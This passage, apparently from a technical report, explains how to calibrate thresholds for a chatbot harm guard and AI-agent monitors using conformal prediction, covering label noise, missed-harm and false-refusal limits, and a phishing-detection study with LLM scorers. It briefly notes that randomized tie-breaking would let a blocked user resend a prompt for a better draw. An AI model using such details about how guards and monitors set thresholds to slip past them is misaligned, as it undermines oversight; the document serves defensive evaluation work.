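Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied the reverse problem, in which detectors set a threshold from normal examples that include a few outliers. The company would face this problem if its 2,000 benign conversations included some undetected harmful ones. Across six image datasets with a 1% limit on false alarms and 3% contamination, the average false-alarm rate was only 0.5%. With clean data, the detectors would have caught about 55% more outliers.

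A theorem by Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, explains both results. Let F(λ) be the share of truly harmful conversations that score below λ, and let F̃(λ) be the same share among conversations labelled harmful. In the terms used here, their theorem gives

$$\text{missed-harm rate} \le \alpha - \mathbb{E}\left[\tilde F(\hat\lambda) - F(\hat\lambda)\right]$$

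where λ̂ is the threshold computed from the noisy labels and the expectation averages over calibration sets. If the wrongly labelled conversations tend to score lower than the harmful ones, F̃ exceeds F and the actual rate is below α. Sesia and colleagues prove that noise is harmless in this way under two conditions. Benign conversations must generally score lower than harmful ones, and labelling errors must not depend on a conversation's content once its true class is fixed.

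Label noise also made conformal methods more cautious in experiments with human labels. In *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) calibrated an image classifier using labels from single annotators, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. The prediction sets were meant to include the majority's label 90% of the time and did so about 93% of the time. In another experiment, the classifier had to find every object in a photograph, and annotators made an average of 1.75 errors per image. Conformal risk control still kept the average share of missed objects within the limit. However, Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues also prove that there is no general guarantee, because for any noise that changes the distribution of the labelled data, some score function gives worse coverage than it would with clean labels.

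### Errors that break the bound

Wrongly including 15 benign conversations in the company's harmful set can only slightly weaken a limit on missed harm. In the worst case, all 15 score above the threshold, so every permitted miss is a harmful conversation. Bashari and colleagues' bound then allows a missed-harm rate of at most 2.06% instead of 2%. The effect grows with the proportion of wrong labels. If the company counted every blocked conversation as harmful, and 30% of its harmful set were benign conversations blocked by mistake, a 5% limit could permit a missed-harm rate of about 7%.

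Wrongly leaving out harmful conversations is more serious. If reviewers overlook them at random, the remaining examples are still representative and the guarantee holds. But reviewers are more likely to overlook subtle cases, such as a dangerous request phrased as a chemistry exercise, and the guard probably gives these low scores too. If reviewers overlook the lowest-scoring 5% of harmful conversations, a threshold calibrated to miss 5% of the rest will miss almost 10% of the total. These errors depend on content, so the reassuring result from Sesia and colleagues does not apply.

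*Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work on label noise, simulates a ten-class problem with 5% of labels wrong. Spreading the errors evenly raised coverage from 90% to about 94%, but relabelling the rarest class as the most common one lowered it. As a medical example of the second kind of error, the paper describes annotators who are likely to mark a rare abnormal case as normal. Reviewers looking for rare harm among mostly benign conversations could easily make the same mistake.

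*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) points out that a guarantee calibrated on noisy labels does not automatically hold for the true ones. To extend its certificate from its reviewers' labels to a better standard of harm, the company needs an argument about the reviewers' errors.

### Correcting the threshold or the labels

If the company knows how often its labels are wrong, it can estimate what the threshold would have been with correct ones. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) does this for a simple noise model with a known error rate. For the harmful set, with a share ε of benign conversations mixed in at random, the calculation is

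$$F(\lambda) = \frac{\tilde F(\lambda) - \varepsilon B(\lambda)}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

where B(λ) is the share of benign conversations that score below λ. In the example, ε is 3% and B is close to 1 at any reasonable threshold. A 2% missed-harm rate then corresponds to 4.94% of the labelled set, or 24 conversations: the 15 benign ones and 9 harmful ones.

This is only an estimate. To turn it into a guarantee, Sesia and colleagues subtract an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 500 harmful and 2,000 benign examples, the allowance is about 3.3 percentage points. That is more than the 2% target, so the guaranteed version would flag everything. Their less cautious version would return the uncorrected threshold here.

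The labels' error rate is rarely known. The method of Sesia and colleagues can work with a range of possible rates. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) corrects a threshold that changes as labels arrive, but it requires a known rate and uniform errors. A cruder correction lowers the target by about twice the noise level and works for any kind of noise, but with 3% noise it would make a 2% target negative.

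Checking the labels is usually more practical. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) cleaned an image dataset automatically before calibration and obtained smaller, more informative prediction sets at all four sample sizes tested, from 500 to 9,500. But when Bashari and colleagues deleted the most outlying examples without checking them, they also deleted unusual but normal ones, which raised the false-alarm rate to 2.7%, above the 1% limit. The company would make the same mistake if it deleted its lowest-scoring harmful conversations on the assumption that they were mislabelled, because some of them will be the attacks that are hardest for the guard to detect.

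Bashari and colleagues had much better results when people checked the 50 most suspicious examples and removed only the confirmed errors. The false-alarm rate was 1.0%, and the detectors caught about 52% more outliers than with the contaminated data, close to the 55% gain from perfect cleaning. When the researchers instead used 50 randomly chosen, correctly labelled examples, the detectors caught no outliers, because 50 examples are too few to support a 1% false-alarm limit.

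Their theorem covers at most α(n + 1) checks, which is 10 for the company's harmful set with a 2% limit. In one experiment, the error rate stayed within the limit even with more checks than the theorem covers. If the company rechecked the 25 lowest-scoring conversations in its harmful set, it would find all 15 mistakes and be left with the same 485 examples as with perfect labelling. λ would then be the ninth lowest score among them.

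Rechecking the harmful set does not find harmful conversations that reviewers marked as benign. The ones that matter most have low guard scores, so searching by score would miss them too. A second reviewer can label a random sample of the benign set to estimate how many harmful conversations it contains.

### Language models as labellers

A language model can label far more conversations than a team of reviewers, but its errors are unlikely to be random. If the labelling model and the guard had similar training, they may both miss the same attacks. Those attacks would be missing from the harmful set and would also get low scores from the guard, and together these errors would break the bound.

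A small sample with human labels can correct for this. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine N examples that have only model labels with n examples that have both kinds. For each threshold, they estimate the error rate as

$$\hat R(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde L_j(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L_i(\lambda) - \tilde L_i(\lambda)\right)$$

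where L is the loss according to the human label and L̃ the loss according to the model's. The first term is the error rate that the model's labels imply. The second measures, on the human-labelled sample, how far those labels are off. On average the estimate is correct however bad the model is, whereas simply pooling the two sets of labels offers no such protection. The procedure then chooses a threshold using an upper confidence bound on this estimate.

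For example, a language model might label 20,000 conversations and find that 1% are harmful and score below a candidate threshold. People and the model both label another 1,000. Among those below the threshold, the model mislabels 8 harmful conversations as benign and 2 benign ones as harmful. It therefore undercounts by 6 in 1,000, so the correction adds 0.6 percentage points, for an estimate of 1.6%.

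This helps more when the labelling model agrees with the reviewers more often. With the ten disagreements above, the standard error is about 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.40 for the 1,000 human labels alone. With four disagreements, evenly split between the two kinds, it would be about 0.22. Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on image classification and on deciding when a language model can stop reading a text early, rather than on harm labels.

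The example estimates a joint rate, the share of all conversations that are both harmful and missed. The missed-harm rate is the share of harmful conversations that are missed. To bound it, the company can set the loss to 1 − α for a harmful conversation that scores below λ, −α for a harmful one that scores λ or higher, and 0 for a benign one. The average loss is then at most zero exactly when the missed-harm rate is at most α.

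The method requires both samples to come from the same population, so reviewers can't concentrate on the conversations they find most suspicious. If 0.5% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five harmful ones, and the correction for missed harm would depend almost entirely on those five.

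## Setting a threshold whose error rate holds on average

Once the guard is frozen and the labels are checked, the company can compute a threshold by sorting one list of scores and counting along it. It needs only the 500 harmful conversations to limit missed harm, and only the 2,000 benign ones to limit false refusals. This method is split conformal prediction applied to a single class, and it guarantees that the error rate stays within the chosen limit on average.

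### The threshold for missed harm

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the harm scores of n harmful conversations, and let S₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ S₍ₙ₎ be the same scores in increasing order. For a target rate α, the threshold is

$$\lambda = S_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Suppose the company wants to miss at most 2% of harmful conversations. Then α(n + 1) is 0.02 × 501 = 10.02, so k is 10 and λ is the tenth lowest harmful score. The guard flags everything at or above λ, so in the sample it misses only the nine conversations that score lower.

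If a new harmful conversation is exchangeable with the n old ones, then

$$P(S_{n+1} < \lambda) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

For the company, k/(n + 1) is 10/501, or 1.996%.

The proof extends the earlier rank argument to tied scores. A conversation is "low" if at most k of the n + 1 scores, including its own, are less than or equal to its score. If the guard misses the new conversation, its score is below S₍ₖ₎, so at most k − 1 of the old scores are less than or equal to the new score. Including the new score itself brings the count to at most k, so the new conversation is low.

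At most k of the n + 1 conversations can be low. All the low conversations score no higher than the highest-scoring low one, and by definition at most k conversations, including that one, score no higher than it does. Exchangeability makes all n + 1 conversations equally likely to be low, so the chance that the new one is low, and therefore the chance of a miss, is at most k/(n + 1).

If no scores are tied, exactly k conversations are low and the chance of a miss is k/(n + 1). Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates conclude in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) that the method uses nearly all of the permitted error. Without ties, the error rate is on average no more than 1/(n + 1) below the target, which is 0.2 percentage points with 500 examples. Ties can make the gap much larger.

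### The threshold for false refusals

To limit false refusals, the company counts down from the highest benign score in the same way. With 2,000 benign conversations and a 1% limit, α(n + 1) is 20.01, so k is 20. The company sets λ just above the 20th highest benign score, because the guard also flags scores equal to λ. The guard then refuses at most 19 benign conversations in the sample, and the chance that it refuses a new benign conversation is at most 20/2,001.

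An equivalent method gives each new conversation x a conformal p-value:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Here s(x) is the new conversation's harm score, the Sᵢ are the benign calibration scores, and # counts those at least as high as s(x). Flagging whenever p(x) ≤ α produces the same decisions as the threshold. For example, if 14 of the 2,000 benign conversations score at least as high as a new one, its p-value is 15/2,001, or 0.75%. The guard would flag it under a 1% limit but not under a 0.5% limit.

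The p-value tests whether the new conversation could plausibly be one more draw from the benign set. A p-value of 0.75% does not mean that the conversation has a 0.75% chance of being benign, because the formula uses no harmful examples and no information about how common harm is. To limit missed harm, the company would instead count the harmful calibration scores at or below s(x) and release the conversation when p(x) ≤ α.

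One p-value can be compared with several limits. Bista and colleagues propose clearing emails automatically if their p-value is above 10%. Emails with p-values between 1% and 10% go to an analyst, and those between 0.5% and 1% go to a specialist. The system blocks emails at or below 0.5%, but staff can reverse the block. On average, at most 10% of legitimate emails are not cleared automatically, and at most 0.5% are blocked. A chatbot operator could use the same method to decide how to respond to suspicious conversations.

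### The smallest usable calibration set

The rule requires k to be at least 1, so the calibration set must contain at least 1/α − 1 examples, which is 49 for a 2% limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer examples, the company can guarantee the limit on missed harm only by flagging everything, and the limit on false refusals only by flagging nothing. Its 500 harmful conversations can support a limit as low as 1/501, or 0.2%, but only if the guard misses none of them. Its 2,000 benign conversations can support a 0.1% limit on false refusals, with one false refusal permitted among them.

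Having more than the minimum number of harmful examples can make the threshold stricter than necessary. With a 1% limit and 99 harmful examples, the guard misses 1% on average. With 198 examples, k is still 1, so the guard misses 0.5% on average and refuses more benign conversations than the limit requires. One more example raises k to 2 and the average miss rate back to 1%. Rounding k down has little effect once k reaches 10 or so.

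### Errors that come in degrees

In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the rule to losses that can take any value between 0 and 1. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss from conversation i when the threshold is λ, and let R̂(λ) be the average of these losses over the calibration set, called the empirical risk. In terms of a harm score, the rule picks the largest λ that satisfies

$$\frac{n\hat R(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

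The expected loss from a new conversation is then at most α.

Suppose reviewers rate the severity of each harmful conversation from 0 to 1. A conversation's loss is its rating if the guard misses it and 0 if the guard flags it. With 500 conversations and an α of 0.02, the losses in the sample can total at most 0.02 × 501 − 1 = 9.02. The guard could miss nine conversations rated 1, or 90 rated 0.1.

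The guarantee has several conditions:

- The calibration conversations and the new one must be exchangeable.
- The loss must have a known maximum. If the maximum is B, then B replaces the 1 that the rule adds to the total loss.
- The loss must never fall as λ rises.
- Some threshold must keep every conversation's loss at or below α. For missed harm, a threshold that flags everything does this.

The loss must also satisfy a technical condition where it jumps. Missed harm satisfies it because the guard flags a conversation that scores exactly λ.

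To see why the rule works, suppose the company knew the new conversation's loss in advance. It could then choose the largest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 conversations is at most α. This choice treats every conversation alike, so by exchangeability the new one has the same expected loss as any other, which is at most α. The company doesn't actually know the new loss, so it uses the worst possible value, 1. This can only lower the threshold, which never increases the loss.

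When every loss is 0 or 1, this rule gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction. The total loss nR̂(λ) is then the number of misses, which can be at most α(n + 1) − 1. Because it is a whole number, it can be at most k − 1, and the largest threshold with no more than k − 1 scores below it is S₍ₖ₎. For the company, the limit of 9.02 again allows at most nine misses, so the threshold is the tenth lowest score.

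The rule is not very conservative for graded losses either. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1) if the conversations are independent and the losses rarely jump at any particular threshold. With 500 conversations and a 2% limit, the expected loss would be at least 1.6%.

The rule depends on the loss moving in only one direction as λ rises. Suppose the company assigned a loss of 1 to each missed harmful conversation and each refused benign one. Raising λ would then increase some losses and reduce others. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for losses that can move both ways, the rule can produce an expected loss close to the maximum, whatever α the user chose.

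"Conformal Risk Control" suggests replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but it is practical only if the original loss nearly always moves in one direction as the threshold gets stricter. It would not help with the combined loss, because the strictest threshold refuses every benign conversation, so each one would count as an error at every threshold.

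### What "on average" conceals

The company will calibrate only once, so it also needs to know how far the true missed-harm rate might be from the average. This can be calculated exactly if the conversations are independent draws from one source and no scores are tied.

We can replace each harmful score with the share of all harmful conversations that score below it. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for any guard. The true missed-harm rate is the share at the threshold, so it has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

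For the company, this distribution is Beta(10, 491). Its mean is 1.996%, as the guarantee requires, but the true rate exceeds 2% for about 46% of the calibration sets the company might have drawn. The rate is between 1.1% and 3.1% for the middle 90% of sets. The threshold is too high when the lowest harmful scores in the calibration set are unusually high.

The same calculation for other sample sizes, again with a 2% limit, gives:

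| Harmful conversations | Misses allowed | True rate for the middle 90% of sets | Sets with a true rate above 2% | Sets with a true rate above 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | 0.1% to 5.9% | 37% | 22% |
| 500 | 9 | 1.1% to 3.1% | 46% | 7% |
| 2,000 | 39 | 1.5% to 2.5% | 48% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 199 | 1.8% to 2.2% | 49% | under 0.1% |

As the calibration set grows, the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit rises towards one half, but the size of the excess shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The same is true of a limit on false refusals. With 2,000 benign conversations and a 1% limit, the true rate follows a Beta(20, 1981) distribution. It exceeds 1% for about 47% of calibration sets, but for 90% of sets it is between 0.7% and 1.4%.

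*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the average guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the tail determines how often an unfavourable calibration set occurs. High-confidence methods control the tail instead, usually by choosing a stricter threshold. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same Beta distribution to calculate how many examples a chosen confidence level requires.

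Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates point out that these calculations require independent examples, while the average guarantee needs only exchangeable ones. Ties tend to make the true missed-harm rate lower than the Beta distribution predicts, so the distribution still gives a safe bound.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments with conformal risk control show the same pattern. In one, they set a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels that a model missed in medical images, using 1,000 images for calibration. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. In another, they set the same limit on the average share of objects missed in photographs. With 4,000 calibration images, the share averaged 9.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. Both averages are well within one standard deviation of 10%, so a large minority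 of the splits must have exceeded the limit.

Some of that spread comes from measurement, because the researchers tested each threshold on only 781 or 1,000 images. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that an error rate measured on a finite test set varies more than the true rate and follows a Beta-binomial distribution. If the company tested its threshold on 500 fresh harmful conversations, the measured rate would have a standard deviation of 0.88 percentage points over repeated calibrations and tests, compared with 0.62 for the true rate. A measured rate of 3% would therefore not show that anything had gone wrong.

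The same distribution applies to the conversations the company handles after deployment. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that operators who calibrate a classifier once and then reuse it should look at error rates over a finite period. An average guarantee offers little reassurance where a single miss would be a disaster. For example, the company has about an 84% chance of missing at least one of its next 100 harmful conversations, although the chance of missing any given one is just under 2%.

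### When many conversations share a score

The calculations above work best when the guard gives nearly every conversation a different score. Suppose instead that 60 of the company's 500 harmful conversations score 0.1 and none score lower. Any limit on missed harm from 0.2% to 12% then gives the same threshold, 0.1, because raising the threshold even slightly would release all 60. At 0.1, the guard misses no harmful conversations in the sample, but it also refuses every benign conversation that scores 0.1 or more.

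The guarantee still holds, but the company can't use most of the error it was willing to accept. It can check for this before calibrating by listing the guard's distinct scores on its tuning data, with the share of harmful and benign conversations at each. If no threshold gives an error rate close to the target, the company should improve the scores or choose a different target before looking at the calibration set.

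When a language model acting as a guard answers only BLOCK or ALLOW, there is no threshold to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) instead searches for a system prompt that lets through as many benign queries as possible while keeping the missed-attack rate certifiably below α.

### An email test of coarse scores

*ConformalGuard*, the email study discussed earlier, shows how much coarse scores matter in practice. Bista and colleagues assembled 39,935 emails from four public collections and tried to flag at most 1% of the legitimate ones. They used 3,742 emails to tune ordinary thresholds, 2,000 legitimate emails for conformal calibration and 7,991 for testing, including 3,911 legitimate ones. They used the rest to fine-tune BERT, a small language model, to detect phishing. They also prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to return a phishing probability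 for each email. About 71% of the unwanted emails were spam, so the test measured detection of unwanted mail in general more than detection of phishing.

In the table, "flagged" is the share of legitimate emails that the system flagged, and "caught" is the share of unwanted emails.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | Tuned threshold: flagged | Tuned threshold: caught | Conformal threshold: flagged | Conformal threshold: caught |
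|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o, one randomized run | 33 | 3.6% | 87.2% | 0.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of three randomized runs | 105 | 1.9% | 88.2% | 0.5% | 73.2% |

With the conformal thresholds, every scorer flagged less than 1% of legitimate mail. The thresholds made almost no difference for BERT, because its scores were fine-grained enough for the tuned threshold to come close to the target. GPT-4o lost so much detection because its scores allowed one threshold that flagged 0.1% of legitimate mail and another that flagged 1.5%, with none in between. Only the first met the 1% limit, and its detection rate was low.

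Changing the limit on flagged legitimate mail confirms this. GPT-4o's results were identical at every limit tested from 0.1% to 1%, and Claude's were the same at 1% and 5%. Raising the limit to 10% lowered Claude's threshold, which then flagged 6.0% of legitimate mail and caught 97.0% of unwanted mail. BERT's results changed smoothly with the limit. At a 5% limit, it flagged 5.2% of legitimate mail, a small excess that an average guarantee allows.

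Conformal prediction helps by finding a suitable threshold before the test labels are available. It does not improve the scorer's ranking of emails, and Bista and colleagues note that someone who knew those labels could have picked exactly the same thresholds by hand.

### Getting finer scores

Averaging three randomized runs of GPT-4o gave much better detection than a single randomized run, but the single run is a weak baseline. It caught only about half as much unwanted mail as the deterministic version, even though it had more distinct scores. The deterministic version is a fairer baseline, and averaging raised detection from its 56.4% to 73.2%, using three runs instead of one. Averaging both makes the scores finer and cancels some of the random error in each run, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

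Another option is to break ties at random. For each email, the system draws a number U between 0 and 1 and computes

$$p(x) = \frac{G + U(E + 1)}{n+1}$$

where G is the number of calibration scores above the email's score and E is the number equal to it. This lets the system flag some of the emails tied at a score and release the others. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that the average error rate is then exactly α, however many ties there are.

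With random tie-breaking, GPT-4o caught 80.0% of unwanted mail and flagged 1.1% of legitimate mail, averaged over 100 repetitions. Bista and colleagues attribute the slight excess over 1% to chance in the test set. However, 17.2% of the decisions depended on the random draw, and 7.0% differed between repetitions. They kept the deterministic version so that an analyst would always see the same decision for the same email. A chatbot user whose prompt was blocked could resend it and might get a more favourable draw. The operator could prevent this by deriving U from the text of the prompt, but a small change in wording would still produce a new draw.

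If a guard model's logits are available, a score computed from them is usually much finer-grained than a probability the model writes out as text. Using the logits requires no extra computation, so it is worth trying before averaging or randomizing.

### Sample size and workload

Bista and colleagues also recalibrated BERT on smaller samples of the 2,000 legitimate emails. BERT flagged an average of 0.6% of legitimate mail at every sample size, while the standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate examples and having people review every decision until that many are available.

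They report a standard deviation of zero for the full 2,000 emails because they had only one such set. Under the Beta distribution, the standard deviation across fresh sets of 2,000 would be about 0.2 percentage points. The smaller samples all came from the same 2,000 emails, so any sampling error in that set affects all of them. This may be why they average 0.6% rather than the roughly 1% expected in theory for scores without ties.

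To estimate the effect on workload, the researchers simulated an inbox in which 2% of emails were unwanted. With BERT, the conformal threshold produced 25 fewer false positives per 10,000 emails than the tuned threshold (58 versus 83; 95% confidence interval for the difference, 10 to 43) and caught almost as much unwanted mail. This is a modest practical gain, but the tuned threshold was already within the 1% limit. The conformal threshold produced fewer false positives because it was slightly stricter, and an operator could have chosen a stricter threshold without conformal methods.

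### How coarse scores respond to a change of source

Bista and colleagues calibrated on one collection of legitimate emails and tested on another. Coarse scores sometimes hid the effect of this change and sometimes magnified it. Claude flagged 0.8% of Enron emails and 0.6% of SpamAssassin emails regardless of which collection was used for calibration, probably because both put the threshold at the same one of Claude's 11 scores.

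GPT-4o was less stable. It flagged 0.1% of Enron emails when calibrated on Enron, but 1.7% when calibrated on SpamAssassin, well above the 1% limit. The likely reason is the gap between its two nearest thresholds. The lower one was acceptable on SpamAssassin, where it flagged 0.8% of emails, but it flagged about twice that share on Enron. With finer scores, a change of source will usually move the error rate less, but the rate can still exceed the limit, as BERT's did when it rose to 2.1%. A larger calibration set from the old source would not have prevented either failure.

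## Setting a threshold whose error rate holds with high confidence

When the company calibrates a threshold on 500 harmful conversations with a 2% limit, an average guarantee leaves a 46% chance that the threshold will miss more than 2% of harmful conversations. A high-confidence guarantee reduces that chance to at most δ, the failure probability. Setting δ to 5% lowers the threshold from the tenth lowest harmful score to the fifth lowest, so the guard may miss four of the 500 conversations instead of nine.

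### Bounding the true rate at each threshold

This rule is a case of a method from *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021). They developed it for classifiers that return a set of labels, where larger sets lead to fewer errors. Lowering a guard's threshold similarly reduces missed harm, because the guard flags more conversations.

Let R(λ) be the true missed-harm rate at threshold λ. The company uses the calibration set to compute an upper confidence bound, R⁺(λ), for each threshold. At any single threshold fixed in advance, the bound must satisfy

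$$P\left(R(\lambda) \le R^+(\lambda)\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where the probability is over the calibration sets the company might draw. The company then picks the highest threshold for which the bound is below α both there and at every lower threshold. This is the least restrictive threshold that the data can support.

When every loss is 0 or 1, as with missed harm, the company can use an exact bound called the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the conversations are independent and the true rate at λ is R, the number of misses in a sample of n conversations has a binomial distribution. The bound is the largest R for which the probability of getting the observed number of misses or fewer is at least δ. Four misses in 500 give a bound of 1.82% and five give 2.09%, so the company can allow only four.

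The company can also check the count directly. A threshold with m misses among n harmful conversations passes if

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j} \le \delta$$

The sum is the chance of seeing m or fewer misses if the true miss rate were exactly α. With 500 conversations and a limit of α = 2%, it is 2.8% for m = 4, 6.5% for m = 5 and 46% for m = 9.

If no scores are tied, this sum is also the share of calibration sets that would produce a bad threshold. Setting the threshold at the fifth lowest score therefore gives a true missed-harm rate above 2% for 2.8% of sets and above 3% for less than 0.1% of sets. Under the average rule, the rate is above 3% for 7% of sets.

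### Where the proof uses monotonicity

The company examines many thresholds, and the bound at each one can fail with probability up to δ, so the chance that at least one fails could be well above δ. The method still works because the missed-harm rate never falls as λ rises.

Let λ* be the threshold at which the true rate is exactly α. Any threshold with a true rate above α is higher than λ*. The rule lets the company choose such a threshold only if the bound at λ* is below α, which means the bound has failed there. Since λ* does not depend on the calibration set, the chance of this is at most δ, and failures at other thresholds don't affect this guarantee.

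This proof assumes that the rate changes continuously with λ, although Bates and colleagues note that minor modifications remove this assumption. If the rate were not monotone in λ, unsafe thresholds could lie anywhere in the range, and the company would need bounds that hold at all of them simultaneously.

### What the extra confidence costs

With the fifth lowest score as its threshold, the guard misses 1.0% of harmful conversations on average, which is half of what the company was willing to accept. The lower threshold also refuses more benign conversations. Both costs shrink as the calibration set grows. With a 2% limit and a δ of 5%, the rules compare as follows:

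| Harmful conversations | Misses allowed, average guarantee | Misses allowed, high-confidence guarantee | Average true rate under the high-confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | No threshold possible | – |
| 149 | 2 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 9 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 39 | 29 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 199 | 176 | 1.8% |

The same calculation works for false refusals. With 2,000 benign conversations, a 1% limit and a δ of 5%, the guard may refuse at most 12 of them, compared with 19 if the limit only has to hold on average.

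Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee on alarms for wrong answers to mathematics problems. Both versions kept false alarms within the limit, one on average and the other with high confidence, but the average version caught more wrong answers. The researchers suggest using the high-confidence version when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough calibration examples.

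### The smallest sample that can support a limit

Even a guard that misses nothing in the sample may not have enough examples to support a high-confidence limit. If the true rate were α, the chance of no misses among n independent harmful conversations would be (1 − α)ⁿ. The sample can support the limit only if this chance is at most δ, which means that

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

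| Limit | Average guarantee | High confidence, δ = 5% | High confidence, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

With a δ of 5%, the number of harmful examples required is roughly 3 divided by the limit. Reducing δ to 1% requires about 50% more examples, while a limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many. The company's 500 harmful conversations can support a limit of 0.6% if the guard misses none of them.

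Xin Tong, Yang Feng and Jingyi Jessica Li published this minimum, and the rule for choosing a ranked score as the threshold, in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Neyman–Pearson classification limits the more serious of two errors and minimizes the other within that limit. Their algorithm sorts the held-out scores from the class it must protect and picks the least restrictive rank at which the error rate has at most a δ chance of exceeding the limit. For missed harm, this gives the same threshold as the exact binomial bound. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) restates why the minimum is needed: if the most extreme score in the sample can't provide the guarantee, no other score can.

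Tong, Feng and Li compared methods for keeping error within a 5% limit on 1,000 simulated datasets. Ordinary tuning exceeded the limit about half the time, as did five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data. Their rule kept the true error within the limit in at least 95% of the datasets.

They also applied it to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing. They used half of the 60 to train the classifier, which left 30 to set the threshold. With a δ of 10%, 30 examples cannot support a limit on missed events below about 7.4%, however good the classifier is. The classifier's performance was a tighter constraint, and they suggested accepting a limit of about 20% to keep false alarms at or below 40%.

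Monitors for AI agents face the same shortage. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and predict whether it will do something unsafe. Gao had 69, 372, 100 and 23 independent safe cases in four settings for choosing thresholds that limit the false-alarm rate with 95% confidence. For a 5% limit, the threshold was the 12th highest safe score in the largest set and the highest in the set of 69. The set of 23 was too small even for a 10% limit, which needs 29 cases, so the procedure issued no threshold. A monitor without a threshold raises no alarms, and Gao does not count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

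### Choosing a bound

The exact binomial bound works only when each loss is 0 or 1. For losses between 0 and 1, such as severity ratings, the company needs a different bound. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If R̂(λ) is the average loss in the sample, the bound is

$$R^+(\lambda) = \hat R(\lambda) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 500 conversations and a δ of 5%, the second term is 5.5 percentage points. That exceeds the 2% limit, so the bound would not certify any threshold even if the guard missed no harm. The term is the same at every error rate, although a rate near zero varies much less between samples than one near 50%.

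Bates and colleagues describe three tighter alternatives.

The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound combines a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality with Bentkus's inequality, which limits a tail probability to at most e (about 2.72) times the corresponding binomial probability. For each possible count or average loss, the method uses whichever inequality gives the smaller probability.

The empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance σ̂² of the losses in the sample, so its margin shrinks when the losses vary little:

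$$R^+(\lambda) = \hat R(\lambda) + \hat\sigma\sqrt{2\ell/n} + \frac{7}{3}\cdot\frac{\ell}{n-1}$$

where ℓ stands for log(2/δ). The last term does not depend on the losses. For the company it comes to 1.7 percentage points, which uses up most of a 2% limit.

Betting bounds treat the claim that the true rate is at least α as a wager. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and goes through the conversations one at a time. If the loss on a conversation is L and the size of the bet is ν, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

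$$1 + \nu(\alpha - L)$$

If the true rate is α or higher, wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. When δ is 5%, wealth of 20 or more is therefore enough to certify a threshold. With a 2% limit and a fixed bet of 0.7, each caught conversation multiplies wealth by 1.014 and each miss multiplies it by 0.314. After 500 conversations, the final wealth is 31 with three misses, which is enough, but only 9.6 with four.

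In practice the bettor adjusts each bet using the losses seen so far. Bates and colleagues recommend a version by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, in which the bettor makes larger bets when the losses have varied little. The result can depend on the order of the conversations, so the company has to fix the order before it sees the losses.

The table applies each bound to the company's 500 harmful conversations, with a 2% limit and a δ of 5%. The middle columns show how many of these conversations the guard could miss if reviewers gave every miss a severity of 1, or every miss a severity of 0.1.

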